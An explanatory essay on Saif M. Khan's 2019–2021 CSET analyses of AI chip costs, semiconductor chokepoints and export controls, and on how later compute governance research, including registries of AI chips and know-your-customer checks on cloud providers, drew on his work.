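# The influence of Saif M. Khan's chip analyses on compute governance research

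## Khan's argument that advanced AI needs advanced chips, 2019–2020

Compute governance uses control over computing power and the hardware that supplies it ("compute"), or information about them, to pursue policy goals for artificial intelligence (AI). For example, governments may restrict exports of the chips that train AI systems or require cloud providers to check who rents those chips. Several of the field's premises appear in publications that Saif M. Khan wrote between 2019 and 2021 as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Khan argued that the most capable AI systems depend on the most advanced chips, and that a few countries control the production of those chips.

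The publications, in order:

- December 2019: an early paper on export controls, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*
- April 2020: *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, with Alexander Mann, a technical report that CSET later updated
- April 2020: *Why AI Chips Matter*, a policy brief that condenses the technical report
- April 2020: *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, with Carrick Flynn
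- October 2020: *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China: Current Policies and Trends*
- January 2021: *The Semiconductor Supply Chain: Assessing National Competitiveness*, with Mann and Dahlia Peterson
- January 2021: *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*

Tim Hwang connected chips with the politics of AI before Khan did. He argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that hardware shapes how fast machine learning advances, which methods researchers choose and where people can use the results. Khan's CSET colleague Ben Buchanan supplied a popular shorthand, the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, but his paper came out in August 2020, four months after *AI Chips*. Khan and Mann added an engineering and cost argument for why the newest chips in particular should matter.

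### Chips, fabs and process nodes

A chip is a piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn on and off to represent ones and zeros. Engineers design the circuit with specialized software. A factory, called a fab, builds many copies of it on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into individual chips. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that fabs can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. Many companies that design AI chips own no fabs and pay a foundry, a firm that manufactures other firms' designs. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

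A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. The industry labels nodes in nanometres (16 nm, 10 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. The label stopped matching a real dimension of the transistor decades ago, according to EmbeddedRelated. The main parts of a "7 nm" transistor measure well over 7 nm, so the number is better read as a product name.

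In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) counted every chip at 16 nm or below as "state-of-the-art". In 2020 that included the four most advanced generations, with technology up to five years old. This generous cut-off affects how to read the cost figures below.

### Why specialized chips gained on general-purpose ones

Khan and Mann start from Moore's Law, the observation that chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. In the summary CSET published, they date this pace from the 1960s to the 2010s. For most of that time, specialized chips were a poor investment because central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, sold in huge volumes and kept improving.

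Khan and Mann argued that as CPU progress slowed, specialized chips would keep their lead over CPUs for longer, giving their makers more time to recover design costs from a small market. For example, if a specialized chip performs ten times as well as the CPUs of its day and CPU performance doubles every two years, CPUs catch up in under seven years. If the doubling takes four years, they need more than thirteen. Transistors had already shrunk to a few atoms across, each further step required more money and talent, and CPU progress had slowed. Meanwhile, AI had created a large market for chips that do one kind of calculation well.

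They counted three types of hardware as AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs) mostly train AI systems, running the calculations through which a system learns from data. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, mostly handle inference, the running of a system after training. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have circuits fixed for a particular purpose, and designers can build them for training or inference.

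All of them exploit the fact that training and running a neural network consist mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another's results. A CPU works through instructions largely in sequence and uses much of its circuitry to handle whatever comes next. An AI chip can drop much of that circuitry and perform thousands of identical operations in parallel.

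AI chips also save transistors by using lower precision. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so a chip can store numbers in 16 or 8 bits where scientific software might use 32 or 64, and multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on dedicated circuits gives a roughly tenfold gain over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI chips also keep data close to the arithmetic circuits, because a processor does no useful work while waiting for data. Khan and Mann give the example of a chip that holds an entire AI algorithm. Finally, programming languages written for these chips translate AI code into instructions that run efficiently on them.

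Khan and Mann wrote that, together, these features make AI chips tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs for AI work. They equated a thousandfold efficiency advantage over CPUs with 26 years of CPU improvement. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so their figure implies that CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, or grows about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals a little under nine years of improvement. At the classic two-year doubling pace, a thousandfold gain would take 20 years.

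The figure depends heavily on the rate of CPU progress. If that progress slows further, the number of years rises even if the AI chip doesn't improve. The figure also measures only calculations per unit of energy, which is one part of cost.

Slower progress in transistors strengthens the case for specialized design but weakens the case for the newest node, because a chip from an older fab falls behind less quickly. This tension affects the rest of the argument. Khan and Mann replied that new nodes still bring faster and more efficient transistors, with more room for specialized circuits, and that these gains alone justify the cost. They built a cost model to test this claim.

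### The price of a chip at each node

TSMC does not normally disclose what it charges for a wafer, so Khan and Mann estimated it. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, went through the method in detail. Khan and Mann used 23 TSMC fab sites to fit a trend to capital investment per wafer of yearly capacity. They assumed that this capital loses 25.29% of its remaining value each year. In TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018, depreciation equals 24.93% of revenue, and they used this ratio to scale up the capital used to a full selling price.

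For 5 nm, the investment is $16,746 per wafer of yearly capacity, and about a quarter of that, $4,235, is used up in the first year. Dividing $4,235 by 0.2493 gives a wafer price of $16,988. For 7 nm, the investment is $14,267, but the process had been in production since 2018, so only about $9,200 of value was left at the start of 2020. The same two steps give $2,330 used up that year and a wafer price of $9,346.

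| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Estimated price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Estimated price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Implied chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

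The last two rows show why a 5 nm wafer costs 82% more than a 7 nm wafer while the chip costs only 2% more. The model holds the number of transistors constant, not the area. The same circuit takes up much less silicon at 5 nm, so one wafer yields about 71 copies, compared with about 40 at 7 nm. This 1.78-fold increase in chips per wafer nearly cancels the 1.82-fold increase in wafer price. The transistor densities TechPowerUp reported fit this reading, since they rise 3.3-fold between 10 nm and 5 nm, as does the implied number of chips per wafer.

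Most of the price difference between those two wafers comes from the age of the equipment. The 5 nm investment is only 17% larger than the 7 nm one. The rest of the difference arises because the 5 nm equipment was new in 2020, while the 7 nm equipment had already lost about a third of its value. If both processes were the same age, the 5 nm chip would be roughly a third cheaper than its 7 nm equivalent. The nearly equal chip costs in the table therefore reflect only that year and understate what a new node eventually saves.

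The model has other simplifications. The figures assume a chip of about 600 square millimetres at 5 nm, and the same circuit would need more than 1,000 at 7 nm and about 3,500 at 16 nm. Lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can usually expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. A designer on an older node would therefore have to split the circuit across several chips and pay for the links between them, and the table leaves that out. The model also treats the whole chip as if it shrank with the transistors, but connection pads and analogue parts do not, according to EmbeddedRelated. That is a bigger problem for small controller chips than for a large processor full of arithmetic circuits and memory. The prices cover only what the foundry charges, not design, packaging, testing or the designer's profit.

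Jones, whose company sells its own detailed cost models, objected to the accounting. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so even new 5 nm capacity loses less than 20% of its value in a year, not the 25% that Khan and Mann assumed. Foundries also earn lower margins on new processes and higher margins on old ones whose equipment is paid off, but Khan and Mann applied one margin to every process. Jones concluded that their estimates are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, but not wrong by an order of magnitude.

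Both errors made Khan and Mann's thesis look weaker. If old wafers cost more than they estimated and new wafers cost less, then new nodes are better value than the table suggests. The correction therefore strengthens their argument, although it also shows that their figures, which some of the trade press had taken for TSMC's actual prices, were imprecise.

### Electricity over the chip's life

Khan's argument rests mainly on the cost of electricity. Smaller transistors use less energy for each calculation, and a chip in a data centre may run day and night for years. The modelled chip is only 28% cheaper to buy at 5 nm than at 16 nm, which is too small a difference to show on its own that old chips are impractical.

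Write *P* for the purchase price of a chip and *E* for its yearly electricity bill. Over the three-year life that Khan assumed, the total cost is *P* + 3*E*. For an old chip and a new one that do the same work at the same speed, the ratio of costs is

(*P*ₒₗₔ + 3*E*ₒₗₔ) / (*P*ₙₑᵥᵥ + 3*E*ₙₑᵥᵥ).

This ratio is the old chip's total cost divided by the new chip's total cost. It always lies between the ratio of the two prices and the ratio of the two electricity bills. For 16 nm against 5 nm, the price ratio is about 1.4. Engineering estimates put a 5 nm transistor's power draw at about a third of a 16 nm transistor's, so the electricity ratio is about 3. The older chip therefore cannot cost more than about three times as much as the newer one, however long they run.

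Yet Khan wrote that chips made with state-of-the-art technology are at least 10 times as cost-effective as "similar old technology chips". The two statements are compatible, because Khan's definition counts 16 nm as state-of-the-art. The tenfold penalty must then apply to chips from well before 16 nm, though the brief does not specify the node. A developer limited to 16 nm chips would face a much smaller penalty than one limited to 90 nm chips. The penalty also shrinks when electricity is cheap or the chips sit idle, since idling lowers the electricity bill but not the purchase price. It grows when the chips run for longer than three years.

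### From 10 to 10,000

In the brief, Khan multiplied the newer node's advantage, a factor of at least 10, by the 10 to 1,000 times advantage of a specialized design over an ordinary chip to get a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

Multiplying the gains from chip design and manufacturing node is valid if the first compares a new AI chip with a new CPU and the second compares a new CPU with an old one. The design comparison must use chips from the same node, because comparing a recent AI chip with a CPU from an older node would count the node's gain twice. Khan and Mann framed this comparison correctly, as one between state-of-the-art AI chips and state-of-the-art CPUs. But multiplying also requires that a newer node improve CPUs about as much as AI chips. Khan and Mann listed room for more specialized circuits among the benefits of smaller transistors, so some of the design advantage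 exists only because of the node. The two factors therefore overlap, and comparisons of real products don't separate them. For example, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, a gain that combines new nodes with new designs.

The range also has a simpler flaw. "At least 10" sets only a minimum, so multiplying it by 10 gives at least 100, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives at least 10,000. The result could therefore exceed 10,000, although the range makes that figure look like an upper limit.

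The choice of comparison matters more for policy. The combined figure compares a new AI chip with an old general-purpose chip, the worst available alternative. A laboratory that lost access to the newest AI chips would buy older AI chips rather than old CPUs. The relevant number is then the node factor alone, which Khan estimates at around 10 and which would be lower if the available chips were only slightly old.

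The factor of 10 to 1,000 excludes some costs. It covers training but not inference. Buyers also pay market prices, which in Nvidia's case include a relatively high margin, so customers may not get the full benefit of lower manufacturing costs. Epoch AI notes that large AI systems run on clusters of chips, whose performance depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic.

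### How much a cost gap can prevent

Khan and Mann concluded from this that developing and deploying cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips is "virtually impossible". This also assumes that developers already spend close to what they can afford, and Khan offered some evidence that they do. The computation behind leading systems had doubled every few months since 2012, and computing made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017. He also put the cost of training the leading systems of Google's DeepMind at $5 million to $100 million, but he cited a blog post about OpenAI Five, a different laboratory's system.

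If a training run costs $10 million on the best chips, a tenfold penalty raises the bill to $100 million, which would stop a university and most companies but not a determined government. A thousandfold penalty raises it to $10 billion, which would have stopped nearly anyone at 2020 budgets. "Impossible" is therefore accurate for the comparison with old CPUs but looks doubtful for the comparison with older AI chips.

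For older AI chips, Khan and Mann's argument is easier to defend if it is weakened to a claim about delay. If the largest training runs double in size every four months, a developer who gets a tenth of the computation for the same money is a little over a year behind the frontier. The gap does not close by itself, since the frontier keeps moving, and a year may matter a good deal in a military or commercial race.

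They argued for focusing on hardware because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, which leaves the chips. That argument does not depend on the exact multiplier. Khan added that only 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity could produce chips at 16 nm or below, and that firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea controlled essentially all of it. When so few suppliers can provide or withhold these chips, even a modest cost advantage can be used as a policy instrument.

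## Khan's proposals for controlling and monitoring chips, 2019–2021

Khan argued that China needs foreign equipment, software and materials to make advanced chips, and that the United States and a few allies can withhold them if they act together. China would then have to keep importing its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse sales for harmful uses such as weapons design or mass surveillance. He therefore wanted strict controls on chipmaking machines but few restrictions on sales of the chips themselves.

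### From lithography to a list of chokepoints

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) began with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Chipmakers need them for mass production at 5 nm. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made argon fluoride immersion machines, which cover the nodes from 45 nm to 7 nm. Khan estimated that without either type, Chinese fabs would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best.

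The United States already required a licence to export lithography machines for 45 nm and below, but officials often granted it. Khan described a stricter policy under which they would normally refuse the licence, but he did not recommend it. Equipment makers would lose revenue and might move abroad, and China might retaliate.

Four months later, Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, did recommend it. They pointed to a gap in Chinese industrial policy. One state fund spent 65% of its first $12.7 billion on fabs and only 8% on equipment and materials. China was paying for factories that it had to equip with imported machines, while its own firms made about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment.

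Khan and Flynn estimated that if China lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below, Chinese firms' share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% measured in wafers, and from 3% to 0.2% measured in transistors. This long-run estimate assumes that machines already in China wear out and that Chinese firms cannot maintain them. They cited the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua as a precedent, because it halted operations after American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff in 2018. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing equipment in a new fab, so the case provides little evidence of how long an established fab could keep running.

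In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) extended the analysis to the whole industry. They estimated that American firms contribute 39% of the supply chain's value, firms from allied countries and regions 53%, and Chinese firms 6%. They used the term "chokepoints" for inputs that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies produce.

Chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA) software, accounts for only 1.5% of the industry's value, but it is a chokepoint because American firms hold 96% of the market. American firms also hold 44% of the market for fab equipment, Japanese firms 29%, European firms 23% and Chinese firms 1%. By contrast, Chinese firms already have 14% of the market for assembling, testing and packaging chips, so that step gives the United States and its allies little leverage.

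### Eight options

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) proposes eight options based on these chokepoints, with three goals: slowing the construction of Chinese fabs, slowing the improvement of Chinese chip design, and controlling China's access to chips.

| Goal | Option | What governments would control | Main countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fab building | 1A | Lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan |
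| | 1B | Other chipmaking machines | United States, Japan and others |
| | 1C | Both | All of these |
| | 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, Sweden |
| | 3 | EDA software that supports Chinese fabs | United States |
| Slow chip design | 4A, 4B | EDA software and licensed designs for Chinese chip designers | United States, United Kingdom |
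| | 5 | Process design kits, the files that describe a fab's process to EDA software | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Control chip access | 6A | Chips exported from fabs | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| | 6B | Chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software | United States, Japan |
| | 6C | Chips made abroad from controlled designs | United States, United Kingdom |
| | 7 | Designs sent to China for manufacture there | United States and allies |
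| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | United States and other cloud-providing countries |

Khan would first control the equipment and materials that fabs need. He treated controls on chip design as a backup in case those controls failed or proved politically impossible, because Chinese firms could pirate chip design software and American suppliers would lose sales. Controls on chips came last, since they give leverage only if China cannot make the chips itself. Khan and Flynn had already warned that restricting chip exports too early could push Chinese customers towards Chinese fabs.

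Controlling lithography alone would be simple because it requires only the Dutch and Japanese governments, and each type of machine corresponds to a known range of nodes. But China could then concentrate its subsidies on lithography, where the Shanghai firm SMEE was already planning a 28 nm machine. Khan thought that controlling every chipmaking chokepoint would guard against this, because China would have to replace many kinds of machine at once. These broader controls would also restrict American products, which might make it easier to persuade the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs. Controls on photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, would take effect sooner because fabs use them up continuously.

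Khan proposed that the controls cover only items that China cannot make and that every country producing those items take part. Officials would deny export licenses to Chinese fabs by default, but foreign-owned fabs in China could keep importing equipment if they obeyed the controls on chips.

Governments also had to choose a node at which the controls would begin. Khan compared four thresholds using the earlier cost model and a forecast of Chinese equipment purchases:

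| Controls apply at or below | Cost of chips outside the threshold, relative to 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Suppliers' lost gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | $0 | minimal |

The last column covers two years of lost sales from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, minus the cost of making the goods. Khan assumed that replacement fabs outside China would take three years to build. He subtracted a year because suppliers have order backlogs, would get some notice, and ship machines before a fab is finished. He proposed that governments give the affected firms research funding equal to the loss.

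These figures help explain why Khan changed his position. In April 2020, he and Flynn gave top priority to controlling lithography machines for 45 nm and below. By January 2021, he called that threshold the boldest option and considered 28 nm or 16 nm "more sustainably effective", partly because China already had substantial capacity at 40 nm. The 16 nm threshold would cost suppliers about a ninth as much as the 45 nm one, but China could still make chips that cost only five times as much to use as the best ones. The tenfold cost penalty in his earlier brief falls between the 16 nm and 28 nm rows.

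### Why Khan would keep selling chips to China

Khan wanted governments to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing organizations, human-rights violators and firms that work with the Chinese military. He would have let other Chinese customers keep buying chips for peaceful commercial uses. He argued that a broad ban would harm China's economy unnecessarily and could do severe and lasting damage to the American chip industry.

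Losing Chinese customers would do less lasting harm to equipment makers than to chip companies. If Chinese fabs cannot buy machines, the world still needs the same number of chips, so fabs elsewhere expand and buy the machines instead. Equipment makers would lose revenue for a few years, along with some sales that Chinese subsidies had inflated. A chip company that loses its Chinese customers has no comparable replacement for them. The companies' shares of revenue from China do not explain this difference. By Khan's figures, Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, earned 29% of its revenue there and ASML 15%, compared with 27% for Intel and 24% for Nvidia.

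Khan put private Chinese spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion a year in Chinese subsidies. But many of the chips that China imports are re-exported inside phones and computers, and one estimate he cited implies that China itself consumes less than $100 billion worth a year. Even a figure near $100 billion would be more than six times the subsidies, which still supports his argument that a broad ban could cost the American and allied industry more than China was spending to compete with it.

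The exception for military buyers would affect few sales by comparison. The US Department of Defense consumes less than 1% of the world's chips, and Khan doubted that the Chinese military consumes much more. But these small quantities are easy to hide in civilian trade, which makes a rule based on the buyer's identity hard to enforce.

### A proposal to monitor AI chips

Most of Khan's options concern chips in general. In a short box titled "An AI Governance Proposal", he suggested a separate regime for the chips that train the most capable AI systems.

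Under Khan's proposals, sellers would report who bought AI chips, which types and how many, whenever they exported or re-exported the chips to a country of concern or transferred them within one. The United States and its allies could then restrict sales to anyone they found developing or using AI for military purposes, and to anyone whose unsafe or unethical conduct might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. Cloud providers would vet large purchases of AI computing power so that buyers could not rent the chips they were unable to import.

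Khan gave the example of a foreign government using AI to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale to attack the United States and its allies. The United States and its allies could withhold the chips the project needed while investing in AI for their own defence.

The definitions are in the endnotes. The regime would cover GPUs, FPGAs and AI training ASICs that are both leading-edge and built for servers:

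- **Leading-edge:** Khan again drew the line at about 16 nm, but he suggested testing for non-planar transistors, which have a raised, three-dimensional structure, rather than relying on the node's name. For example, Intel's 22 nm process has such transistors and is similar to TSMC's 16 nm process.
- **Server-grade:** Governments could set a performance threshold that only server chips exceed, though Khan gave no number. Smartphones and other consumer devices would be exempt because only clusters of server-grade chips are powerful enough to train advanced systems.

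CPUs would be exempt too, because Khan did not expect them to catch up with AI chips. He also considered separating training chips from inference chips. Anyone who can download a trained system needs only inference chips to run it, so controls on training chips would affect only developers who have to train their own. Many trained systems were public at the time, but Khan expected governments to keep security-relevant ones secret.

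The United States already required limited reports on exports to China, Russia and Venezuela. Khan wanted the rules to require more detail on chip types and volumes, and to cover exports from other countries and chips inside larger computers. Quarterly reports would limit the paperwork.

Khan described several ways to enforce the regime. The United States could act alone through the foreign-produced direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 it had used an expanded version of the rule to cut off Huawei's chip supply, and TSMC had complied. He called this route the simplest and most powerful. Alternatively, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could monitor chips as they leave the fabs. Controls on American chip designs would cover every server-grade GPU and FPGA, but Chinese firms could still have TSMC make chips they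 designed themselves.

Khan worried that a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company in the United States and rent chips anonymously through the cloud. He proposed that cloud providers check the identity and plans of customers whose purchases exceeded a large threshold. Renting chips to a customer could also require a licence if exporting them to that customer would. Later researchers developed know-your-customer rules for cloud providers and registries of AI chips in more detail.

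Khan did not explain how governments would identify unsafe developers. Sales reports show who owns chips but not what the owners do with them, and they would also leave out chips sold to developers within the United States.

### Retaliation and replacement

China could retaliate by restricting exports of materials. It supplied half of American gallium imports and 80% of American imports of rare earths, which chipmakers use as materials and to polish wafers. Khan considered drastic retaliation unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of China. When China briefly restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, other countries began to mine more, and by 2018 China's share of primary production had fallen from 97% to 71%. But China still processed virtually all of the world's mined rare earths, including those from the United States.

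Other critics objected to the United States acting alone. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called for joint export controls among chip-producing countries instead of unilateral ones. Khan agreed, and cited a Boston Consulting Group analysis that predicted the American chip industry would decline under broad unilateral controls.

In *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (2020), Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry, explained how that decline might begin. He agreed with Khan that Chinese firms were very unlikely to replace American equipment within five years, but he thought the danger came from suppliers in other countries. If American machines carried a political risk, fabs would look for alternatives and firms elsewhere would develop them.

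Fuller had some evidence that this was already happening. After American suppliers pulled out of Fujian Jinhua, the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron told other Chinese fabs that they could not trust American machines. American firms said they lost sales as a result. Fuller's industry contacts thought Japanese firms could fill the remaining gaps in two years. Installing the machines and starting production would take another 12 to 15 months, or more than three years in total. A private industry study estimated four to six years for a fab without American equipment, but Fuller thought government subsidies could shorten this. He also expected American firms to move production abroad to escape the controls, although a stricter rule against Huawei in August 2020 made both responses legally riskier.

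Fuller was criticizing American controls on Huawei, not a joint policy with Japan and the Netherlands. If Japan adopted the same controls, Tokyo Electron could not legally take over its American competitors' Chinese customers. The objection therefore does little to weaken Khan's preferred plan for equipment, but it is more serious for his AI chip proposal, because the route he called simplest and most powerful relies on the United States acting alone.

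Fuller had commented on both the 2020 paper with Flynn and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, and Khan answered the objection in endnote 88 of *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. He accepted that Japanese firms might try to develop replacements. (The note describes this as a risk if Japan *does* join the rule, but the reasoning makes sense only if Japan stays out.) But he argued that American firms were so dominant in areas such as measurement and inspection tools that replacing them would be "a tall order for the next decade". He thought narrow use of the rule would keep the risk low, but that overuse could repeat the history of satellites, where foreign firms designed products without American parts to avoid American export controls.

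Khan and Fuller largely agreed on which machines would be hardest to replace. The private study that Fuller cited also named inspection and process control, along with etching. They disagreed about how long replacement would take, and Fuller had more evidence: interviews, the study and the example of Applied Materials, which had fallen far behind in one type of etching tool and regained a leading position within five years. Khan's endnote cites only the size of the American lead to support his estimate of a decade.

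Khan's case for using controls narrowly is stronger. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, likewise argued that wider sanctions make Chinese and foreign firms more willing to help China replace American technology.

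## How compute governance researchers used Khan's work, 2021–2024

Compute governance researchers cited Khan on how AI chips work and how the chip supply chain is structured. They mostly credited other people for registries of AI chips and checks on cloud customers, the two policies that most resemble his own proposals.

A citation, an acknowledgement or an adapted figure shows that an author used Khan's work, but only for the claim it accompanies. The fact that Khan's work was published earlier is much weaker evidence, because two people can reach the same idea separately or take it from a common source. For example, Hwang had already argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that the geography of chipmaking would draw computing power into geopolitics, especially as China invested in both chips and AI, so a later author who makes that argument may not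 have learned it from Khan.

### Two citations in the 2024 framework

The fullest statement of the field's reasoning comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), several universities and other institutes. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it has four properties:

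- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, while nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the connections between them.
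- Its supply is concentrated. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market at 10 nm and below. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

These properties could strengthen three capacities of government. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. An official who can count chips can estimate who is able to train a leading model. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing university researchers or buying new chips and releasing them gradually. Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations, and might use chips that cannot join a cluster above a set size. The authors offer these as options and disagree about which would be desirable.

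Sastry and colleagues' 2024 reference list includes two of Khan's publications. They cite *AI Chips* for the statement that specialized chips make AI systems more efficient and improve their performance, but not for Khan and Mann's larger claim that cutting-edge AI is virtually impossible without the newest chips. Khan and Mann had asked how much more the same work costs on worse chips, whereas Sastry and colleagues ask how much more capable a system becomes with more computation. As evidence that compute is important, they rely on scaling laws, measured relationships in which a model's error falls steadily as computation, data and model size grow. They also report that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years.

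The change of evidence affects what governments should control. If old chips are prohibitively expensive to run, governments should control the quality of chips, and a process node is a sensible threshold. If capability rises with total computation, governments also need to track the number of chips, including slightly older ones.

The other citation is to Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper, one of seven sources on policies that make it harder for particular countries to acquire compute. This reflects only part of their position, since they wanted China to keep buying finished chips.

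Sastry and colleagues also mention the objection that the United States imposed export controls too early and should have kept China reliant on supply chains dominated by democracies. Khan and Flynn had taken this view in 2020, in a paper whose title comes close to stating it, but Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 work by Paul Scharre instead. They cite Khan and Flynn's paper elsewhere, so a missing citation is weak evidence that an author had not read Khan.

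The discussion of supply concentration, the property closest to Khan's work, follows the same pattern. Its sources include Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, British regulators, industry analysts and news reports. Khan's market-share figures were three years old by then, which may explain the choice of sources. On excludability, Khan and Mann had argued that software, data and algorithms make poor targets for controls, but the 2024 paper credits Buchanan for the AI triad and Andrew Trask and colleagues for the "copy problem", the difficulty of controlling information once someone has copied it.

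They name Hwang as one of the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance. They say they arrived at the three capacities by trial and error, inspired by Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. In the acknowledgements, they thank Carrick Flynn, Khan's co-author, for feedback on a draft, but not Khan. Flynn knew Khan's argument well, but an acknowledgement does not show what he contributed.

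### An adapted supply-chain diagram

The clearest borrowing is in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), an essay on competition law that Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua published on the legal site Verfassungsblog. They argued that regulators had paid too little attention to the companies that supply computing power. They adapted their first figure, which shows the compute supply chain, from Khan, Mann and Peterson, as they note in the caption.

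Belfield and Hua divide the chain into five steps: design; fabrication; assembly, testing and packaging; cloud computing; and the training of large models. The first three are the stages of chip production that Khan and his co-authors had analysed. The last two extend the chain to the companies that rent out chips and the developers who use them. Khan wanted to know which countries could withhold chips from China, but Belfield and Hua wanted to know which companies could exploit their position, so cloud providers matter a great deal to their analysis. Belfield and Hua put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the cloud computing market at 61%.

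They also explained why compute is convenient to regulate. A regulator can measure it more easily than talent or data, and can find it in large buildings full of equipment. Remedies are also easier to apply to compute than to talent, since an employee transferred to a competitor by a regulator can leave. Much of this reasoning reappears in the 2024 framework, which Belfield helped to lead.

Khan's analysis may therefore have reached that framework indirectly. Sastry and colleagues include a supply-chain diagram that likewise runs from chip design through fabrication and testing to data centres and AI developers, but they give no source for its design in the caption. They cite Belfield and Hua for other points, such as the difficulty of measuring talent. The evidence links Khan to Belfield and Belfield to the 2024 paper, but it does not prove that the diagram passed from Khan through Belfield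 to that paper.

Using the same chip categories as Khan is weak evidence of his influence. Belfield and Hua assign GPUs to training, FPGAs to inference and ASICs to both, much as Khan and Mann did. But Hwang had discussed the same types of hardware in 2018, and engineers used these terms before any of them. A shared error or unusual estimate would be better evidence.

AI safety advocates who were new to compute also learned about it from Khan's work. Introductory posts and reading lists recommended *AI Chips* to people who wanted to understand integrated circuits or why modern AI training needs specialized hardware. These recommendations do not show that readers adopted his policy views.

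By June 2023, the case for controlling compute was reaching a wider audience. 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview for people interested in reducing large-scale risks, introduced compute, algorithms and data as "the classic triad" and presented compute as the input to control. Authors have less reason to look up who first made an argument once it is this familiar.

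### Khan's monitoring proposal and its successors

Khan's 2021 proposal for monitoring AI chips combined sales reports with checks on large cloud customers. Two later papers developed similar ideas in much more detail. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for verifying compliance with rules on AI training. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how cloud providers could vet customers. The 2024 framework included versions of both.

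| | Khan, 2021 | Later proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | GPUs, FPGAs and training ASICs at about 16 nm or below, built for servers | Data-centre AI chips; Shavit also looks at the speed of connections between chips |
| Sales that companies report | Exports to countries of concern and transfers within them | All transfers of cutting-edge AI chips, in the registry Sastry and colleagues describe |
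| Who runs the system | The United States and its allies | A group of governments that may include rivals |
| Checks on how owners use chips | None specified | Records saved by the chips, backed by inspections |
| Point at which cloud checks begin | A large purchase, with no figure given | A set number of operations, initially enough to train a model like GPT-4 in Egan and Heim's scheme |
| Developers whose safety practices matter | Mainly foreign buyers | Domestic and foreign developers |

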